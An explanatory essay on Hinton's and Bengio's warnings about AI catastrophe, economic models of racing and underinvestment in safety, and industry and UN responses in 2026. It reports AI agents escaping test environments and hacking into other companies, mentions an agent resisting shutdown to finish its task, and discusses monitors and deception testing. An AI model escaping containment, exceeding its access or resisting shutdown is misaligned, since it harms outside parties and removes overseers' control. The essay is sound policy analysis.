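The Science paper is now partly out of date, since it describes AI systems as having limited autonomy. It reports that each year, spending on training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates multiplied effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

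Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This proposal has had little visible effect. The nearest public pledge came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the month the paper appeared. A budget share is hard to check because companies decide what counts as safety. For example, a company could count training a chatbot to follow instructions, which makes it safer but also easier to sell.

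Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors wanted governments to tighten the rules automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and to relax them if progress slowed. This was meant to suit people who disagree about the pace of progress, since sceptics who expect AI to stall would also expect the strict rules never to apply. Developers would carry the burden of proof and have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep the risks acceptable, as aircraft makers already do. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license or halt development.

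Until such laws existed, companies were to publish "if-then" commitments stating what they would do if a model showed a particular dangerous ability. This stopgap has been adopted more widely than the rest of the plan, as voluntary safety frameworks. A few jurisdictions also require some reporting.

In September 2026, Bengio repeated the demands on licensing and the burden of proof in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, and added compulsory liability insurance. Three weeks later, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in a narrower request, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to keep a record of failures.

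### Hinton's reasons and his numbers

Hinton bases his own case on a comparison between brains and digital neural networks. The strengths of the connections in a brain are useful only in that brain, so people can pass on what they know only by slow means such as speech and writing. A digital network can run as thousands of identical copies that each learn from different data and pool the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what all of them learned. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reported that Hinton thought the largest chatbots knew far more than any one person, even though they then had about a trillion connections and a human brain has roughly 100 trillion. By January 2026 he was arguing in a lecture at Queen's University in Canada that digital computation is inherently superior to biological computation, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton*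 (2026).

Hinton also expects the systems to keep improving without much new data. In May 2026 he told an audience in New York that an AI system can pose its own conjectures in mathematics, test them and learn from the failures. A language model could similarly learn when its reasoning leads to a conclusion that contradicts something else it believes. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that Hinton predicted AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came six months later, supports his premise that AI will overtake people intellectually, but not the further claim that such AI would be hostile.

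Hinton supports that claim with an analogy. After his Nobel Prize in October 2024, he told reporters that there are very few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones (Jersey Evening Post, 2024). The analogy is suggestive at best, because animals evolved to compete and survive, while engineers choose what to train an AI system for. Hinton replies that a kind of selection also applies to AI. In his view, human tribalism came from competition between bands of apes, and the race between companies to build the smartest AI will likewise produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us".

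The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that developers are creating "interactive fiction" and not beings of any kind. If he is right, much of Hinton's language is misleading. The shutdown example would still apply to any agent that has a goal and some ability to plan, even if it has no inner life.

Hinton (2024) gave his warning in *Banquet speech*, at the Nobel dinner in Stockholm on 10 December. He began with existing harms, such as mass surveillance and phishing, and moved on to new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets. He said the longer-term threat will come with digital beings more intelligent than people, and warned, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." He blamed companies that chase short-term profits, and asked for urgent research on how to prevent such beings from wanting control.

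Hinton gave no probability in Stockholm, but he has given many elsewhere, for different events. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, dates the first to 2023, when he put the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%. He raised the figure a year later. In June 2024 he told METR that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to account for other people's views. In 2025 he gave 10–20% for AI taking control from people and called it a "wild guess", Fortune reported. That July he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). By June 2026 Lichtenberg was reporting 10–20% for extinction within 30 years.

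Forecasts of when the danger will arrive have changed more than estimates of its probability. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) covers Hinton's September 2026 BBC interview. He said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The presenter asked him about a departing Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable. The same percentage over a shorter period is a more pessimistic forecast. If the risk is spread evenly, 10% over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, while 10% over ten years is about 1% a year.

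Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that same month that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in October that he was not predicting anything specific but wanted to convey that the risk is serious, Constantin reported. He said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that no data or tested model supports the number, although the same objection applies to anyone who is sure that the risk is tiny. Hinton also overreached in the BBC interview, where he called an estimate of 1% silly while insisting that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. In November he compared what may be coming to the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, a disaster on a far smaller scale than extinction (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

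### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio had read about AI safety before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but he admits he did not take it seriously. After using the chatbot, he realized that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He began to think about his children and his grandchild, who "might not have a life" in 10 or 20 years, and decided to devote the rest of his own life to the problem. He said the change was hard because he had been a great promoter of AI's benefits. He describes his motive as "love, not fear", which explains why he went back to the arguments but does not make them stronger.

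At first Bengio also gave a number. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. He based this partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so he must have made some further adjustment to reach 20%.

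Since then he has put more weight on an argument that does not depend on estimating the probability of catastrophe. In the 2025 talk he said that nobody knows this probability, and that the precautionary principle is meant for risks that are extremely severe and of unknown likelihood. He compared AI with geoengineering, which governments avoid because climate models are not good enough to rule out harm. Later that year he said that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of the destruction of democracy, is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

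If advanced AI would cure major diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths, and a 1% risk of catastrophe would no longer be obviously worse than waiting. Hinton's bus analogy overlooks the harm of delay, since a passenger can usually take the next bus. Bengio answers that developers could get most of the benefits from a different kind of AI.

### Where the two men's remedies part

Bengio calls his alternative Scientist AI. He says present models resemble actors because they first learn to imitate people and then to please them. A Scientist AI would learn to explain what it observes. If its training data contained the sentence "I agree with you", it would record that somebody said so, which is true even if the speaker was lying to get a job. It would form hypotheses about the world and give probabilities for answers, but have no goals of its own.

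The Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an ordinary AI agent's planned action would hurt someone. The system would block any action that was too dangerous. Bengio argues that such a prediction takes knowledge but no goals, so the Scientist AI would have no reason to side with the agent. His non-profit LawZero, launched in June 2025 with $30 million from donors, is trying to build the Scientist AI (Fortune (2025)).

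A listener at the talk objected that people could turn such a system into an agent. Bengio conceded that someone could ask it how to achieve an aim, but said that this would remain a human decision. His design therefore addresses loss of control far better than misuse or the concentration of power. Critics also doubt that it will be ready before companies have built much more capable agents. Bengio does not expect companies to stop building agents voluntarily, so he also wants regulation.

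Hinton doubts that people can keep control of something much smarter than themselves, so he wants to change what it cares about. He proposes that developers give AI "maternal instincts", a strong drive to look after people. His model is a mother, who is more capable than her baby but lets its needs govern her behaviour. In an interview with Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he described the underlying fear as AI that "won't need us anymore". He also wants developers to choose training material as carefully as parents choose a child's books, but he complained in May 2026 that "nobody's putting much effort into that". The proposal also faces the problem the whole argument started from, since rewarding caring behaviour may teach a system to look caring rather than to care.

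In the shutdown example, Bengio would remove the payoff of 1, because a system that only predicts has no task to finish. Hinton would leave the agent its task but penalize harm to people by more than any task is worth. The inspections that both men called for in 2024 would raise the chance of catching an agent that resists. Inspectors would find it easier to confirm that a system is under control than that it cares about people, so licensing fits Bengio's plan better than Hinton's. Hinton still calls for global regulation. He expects governments to cooperate eventually, since none of them wants AI to replace humanity, but he is unsure whether they will do so in time.

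## Why competing companies may spend too little on safety without binding rules

Hinton and Bengio both want governments to regulate AI companies, and most of the collective statements assume that a catastrophe is more likely without binding rules. Economists argue that a company may spend too little on safety, even though a catastrophe would ruin it too, because it bears only a small part of the harm it risks and may lose the market to a rival if it slows down to be careful.

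### A company can lose no more than it owns

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $5 billion and cuts the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Its expected benefit to society is 0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion, four times its cost. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most that much in a disaster, so their expected benefit is at most 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. A company that cares only about its value will decline the measure because it costs more than it saves shareholders.

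Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. In this example, society should buy the measure at any price up to $20 billion, while the company will pay no more than $1 billion. The argument applies mainly to disasters that cost more than the company is worth. If the harm were only $500 billion and the company had to pay for all of it, the measure would be worth $500 million to both the company and society.

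Executives and staff might lose their lives as well as their shares, but this adds little to a company's incentive to spend on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. By that figure, the lives of 5,000 employees are worth $50 billion, which makes the measure worth only another $50 million to the company. People may value their own lives far more highly than a regulator does, but a manager who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway still gains little safety by being careful.

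The 0.1-point reduction in risk is an assumption, so the example shows that the company would spend too little but not how large the danger is. If the measure cut the chance of disaster by less than 0.025 points, it would save society less than $5 billion, and the company would be right to decline it. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero can accept the argument and still see no need for new rules.

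### The race between two companies

Suppose two equally strong companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion. If both keep up their safety work, or both cut it, they share the market equally. If only one cuts it, that company moves faster and takes 80%. Each company that cuts its safety work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would make both companies worthless. The table gives each company's expected value in billions of dollars, with company A listed first.

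| | B keeps its safety work | B cuts its safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safety work | 500, 500 | 180, 720 |
| A cuts its safety work | 720, 180 | 400, 400 |

If B is careful, A gets $720 billion (0.9 × 800) by cutting safety spending and only $500 billion by being careful too. If B cuts, A gets $400 billion (0.8 × 500) by cutting and $180 billion (0.9 × 200) by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and end up with $400 billion each, although they would have $500 billion each if neither had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI in July 2026, when lab staff said that no company could slow down alone. A rule that stopped both companies from cutting would make each $100 billion better off, before counting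 any benefit to the public.

Fear of disaster can end this race only if the danger is extreme. With these market shares, a company gains from each cut to its safety work unless that cut adds more than 37.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Harm to outsiders does not affect the company's choice, since the figures in the table would be the same however many of them died. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if a disaster would hurt all the rivals equally, its size cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy, so a severe disaster deters them no more than a mild one.

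### How many rivals there are, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much they mind losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

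If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero at full safety. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
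|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team's chance of winning falls as the field grows. Knowing more about their own and their rivals' capabilities usually adds to the danger because teams can then see when a gamble is worthwhile, such as when a weak team can win only by cutting corners or a leader has a rival close behind. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

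In this model each team chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, and they reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model safety research advances at a steady rate g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, which summarizes how dangerous an all-out race would be:

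- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either a race or mutual restraint.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, but restraint is.

For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, each firm can keep to a safe pace because it knows the other would respond to any acceleration by racing. Companies that fear a disaster enough might therefore restrain themselves without any law, which is impossible under the payoff table.

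This restraint is fragile, however. If safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. Restraint also requires each firm to see what the other is doing, but AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that speeds up in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range restraint breaks down if the delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Knowing what a rival is doing therefore makes a single decision more dangerous but competition over a long period safer. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate which of the three ranges today's companies are in.

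### Three labs and a common speed limit

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put illustrative numbers on a race between three labs. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by at least

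Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of dominating the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month. If a rule set the same pace for all labs, none could gain a lead, and together they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

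In Gan's main scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the chance falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved under the rule.

The 75% starting risk is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. The comparison between racing and coordination is therefore more informative than either percentage. Gan counts only the labs' own losses, so in his model the race is faster than is best even for their shareholders.

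More safety research reduces risk less than one might expect, because labs use some of the added safety to go faster. When Gan raised every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power in his model, racing labs also increased their capability research, and the risk fell only from 75% to 54%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race.

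Gan found that labs would also slow to the coordinated pace without a speed limit if they all immediately published what they learned about making AI more capable, because no lab could get ahead. But the catastrophe in his model comes from misaligned AI, so he does not count the misuse that Bengio fears from open publication.

### How much risk and delay a society should accept

A society that avoided every risk from AI would also give up its benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The answer is until

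v(c) = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate with AI, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, and it rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, which makes g/δ 10. If people keep getting substantial satisfaction from extra wealth (logarithmic utility), v rises slowly, and the society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the satisfaction from extra wealth falls off faster, as many economists assume, the society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and the society should not use the AI at all.

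Longer lives are a stronger reason to accept risk than greater wealth is. With the more cautious assumption about wealth, Jones calculated that a society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to about 5% for 10% growth. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%. So even a government that counted every death might allow considerable risk. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view many people would reject. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk.

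Acemoglu, who won the economics Nobel in 2024, studied waiting with his colleague Todd Lensman. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. A sector should switch once

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − G)].

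The left side is the immediate gain in output, where N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the disaster rate people currently expect (μλ), the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η), and the lasting loss from being stuck. That lasting loss depends on the damage δ, the discount rate ρ, and the growth rates g and G of the old and new technologies.

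A faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption. When the potential damage is large, it grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come. In an example with a 20% chance of disaster, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt a technology that grows at 2.6% a year, but almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

A private firm uses the same formula but counts only its own damage, γ, which is smaller than δ, so it switches too early. A tax equal to the part it ignores, μλη × (δ − γ)N/(ρ − G), would correct this. Suppose the damage is four times a sector's output and the firm counts half of it. With the example's figures, the tax starts at 71% of output for the slower-growing technology and 500% for the faster one. If officials cannot set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous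 sectors from using the technology until it has proved safer.

They call this a first attempt and advise caution about the results. They assume that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. If people learn mainly by using the technology, they learn less from delay, and some early experiments may be worthwhile. The model covers the adoption of AI across the economy, whereas most of the laureates' warnings are about its development.

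In his 2025 paper, Jones turned to how much a society should spend on making AI safer. If s is the share of income it spends, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

His cautious figures are an effectiveness of 0.01 (spending 1% more cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level), a risk of 1%, and a value of life of 180 years' consumption. With these, the best amount to spend each year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of national income. His main assumptions raise it to 15.8%, and the average across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions is 8.1%, even though he gives no weight to future generations. But in a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it.

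Governments might not spend such sums either. Replying to Jones in *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looked at asteroid defence, which also protects every country at once. She estimated that American spending on it implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones's method would suggest, and most other countries spend almost nothing. A country that pays for AI safety likewise bears the whole cost while every country shares the benefit. National rules could therefore correct companies' incentives and still leave the world spending too little.

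### What else might make companies careful

Some safety work, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, pays for itself because it improves the product. In the opening example, the company would buy the $5 billion measure if it also brought in more than $4 billion of extra profit. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, teams similarly choose full safety when skipping precautions gains them little. But other precautions add expense or delay without improving the product. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

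Business customers can also push for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI and pay when the AI fails. These firms will pay more for safer AI, which gives its developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally increases that investment. The paper's model leaves out catastrophic risks, where this incentive is much weaker. A bank will pay for an AI that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but it has little reason to pay extra to prevent a stranger from using the same AI to design a virus.

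A company may also take care to protect its reputation, since customers can leave after an embarrassing failure. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. A company can therefore slow down on its own after a serious failure, though concern for its reputation may not be the reason. Reputation encourages safety best when failures are visible and small enough for the company to survive and learn from. Until something goes wrong, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has been careful or just lucky.

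Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and the economist Joshua Gans found that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. It lets companies experiment and penalizes only those that do damage. Liability is a serious alternative to licensing when a company can afford to pay for the harm. But if a company with $1 trillion caused a $20 trillion disaster, a court could collect no more than $1 trillion. Competition between labs also weakens liability. In Gans's model, making each lab account for all the danger it added for the industry, while the race continued, cut the risk from 75% to 33%, still far above the 6% under a common rule.

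*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring AI companies to insure against catastrophes. Insurers could then check on the companies before a disaster instead of after it. They are not competing to build AI, so they could insist on minimum precautions that competition would otherwise erode. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, so its incentives, like the companies', weaken once the possible loss exceeds what it could pay. Because a company has little reason to insure voluntarily against damage it could never pay for, the insurance would have to be compulsory, which would make it a binding rule.

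## Developers who share the warning and keep building

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic describe the race between AI companies much as the economists do, although they are competing in it. They say that the danger is real, that a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals, and that governments should therefore set common standards. Critics say this view suits the companies' own interests.

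### Why they stay in the race

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the only one of the three with a Nobel Prize. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain is "probably only a few short years away". He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He thinks they are not doing so, because companies and countries are racing and "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology".

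Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote more bluntly, in a personal capacity, that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also reported a technical reason to continue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks researchers need more powerful AI to work out how to make later AI safe. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because of its benefits, though they also want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

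Bengio criticized the first of these reasons in an appeal to AI staff, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that each American company claims only it would use the technology morally. They cannot all be right, and every company that joins the race for this reason adds a competitor, which usually makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company can also help by slowing down alone, since even one cautious lab lowered the risk in Gan's model. Fear of careless rivals is therefore a better argument for common rules than for racing.

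### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body would update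 the tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies so that they couldn't tune their models to pass. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

The body would begin as an American one, and Hassabis hopes it would lead other countries to agree on shared standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive Hassabis offers is access to the American market. China instead wants a global organisation open to all countries. A review before release would also not have covered one of the two OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

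Hassabis had already discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and rival companies, and he hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Altman and Amodei want something similar. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all three favour outside testing before release and a body that can restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. They also want the United States to set the terms.

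### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two weeks after Hassabis's essay, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Those tools would have to include a way to verify that rivals were slowing down too.

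The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they did not specify a level of danger at which one should. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Some want more than that, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

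The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on 28 July to more than 1,200 the next day and more than 1,300 by early September. The signatories are individuals, not companies, and include Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals, with the aim of using it on the alignment problem and keeping people involved in the process.

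Amodei soon went further than the statement he had signed. In an essay published on 12 September, he argued that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to CNN's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026). Altman also supported a voluntary slowdown, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

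### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

Eleven days later both men briefed the United Nations Security Council. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, after AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, lists two other speakers: Bengio, who went first, and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

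Bengio named misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as global threats. He said developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. He also wanted licensing, compulsory insurance, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Companies had said they would slow down if they could, but that competition prevented it. Bengio told the Council, "They can," but advised governments not to count on companies to do so.

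Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, quotes him as saying, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," and promising to do so again. He thereby conceded Bengio's point that a company has a choice. Altman also called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that is much stricter than Jones's calculations, which allow some risk in return for fast growth. In practice, Altman asked only that companies not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Bengio would have independent experts judge that case, while Altman wanted common standards that let countries compare evidence and verify compliance.

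Amodei warned that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he asked states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but said the problem was bigger than any one company.

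The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country "rejects" global regulation of AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, instead promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

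The American refusal leaves some room for cooperation. In June a State Department official said the government was talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States and China had also discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. An American-led body like the one Hassabis proposes would fit this position better than an institution under the United Nations.

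### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some sceptics think the warnings are advertising, because a company that calls its AI dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that September, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Other sceptics suspect the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow.

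Bengio told the Council that he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had confirmed the agents' dangerous behaviour. This is a good answer to doubts about the incidents, but it cannot confirm forecasts of something far worse. The history also suggests that the warnings are not only marketing. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, and neither runs a company that sells frontier AI.

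The suspicion that these developers want rules that favour them is harder to dismiss. Brookings, an American think tank, described a standards body that AI executives proposed to the G7 governments as "obviously self-serving". Under Hassabis's plan, the leading companies would pay for the body that tests them and advise on its first tests. They would also gain what he calls "significant prestige" from the title of Frontier Lab. But the plan would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are below the threshold, so the burden would fall on the leading companies. Altman also told the Council that standards should not entrench established companies.

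Brookings still recommended that the G7 accept the offer and make it enforceable. That is reasonable, because a rule can serve both a company and the public. In the prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish company and one worried about the risks would each ask for a rule that also binds its rivals.

### Whether people who believe the warnings should leave

Jacob Coxon resigned publicly on 7 September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He believed that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them and raced anyway.

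Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic, Marks and Evan Hubinger, agreed with much of this. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and acknowledged that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two disagree with Coxon more about what an employee should do about the danger than about the danger itself.

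Bengio sided with Coxon in October and asked staff who truly prioritize safety to leave. He granted that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubted that sufficient regulation would come in time. Bengio had an interest in staff leaving, since he was recruiting for his non-profit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

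One argument for staying is that if worried people leave, unworried people will make the decisions. The strength of this argument depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, directly speeds up the development they fear. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour may do more good by staying, if managers act on the results. Staff can also pressure their employers together, and "Pacing the Frontier" attracted attention because its signatories still worked at the companies.

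### What would show that the concern is sincere

An executive's conduct is better evidence of sincerity than a speech to the Security Council, since a cynical executive could give the same speech. Conduct is especially good evidence when it requires the company to give something up or when outsiders can check it.

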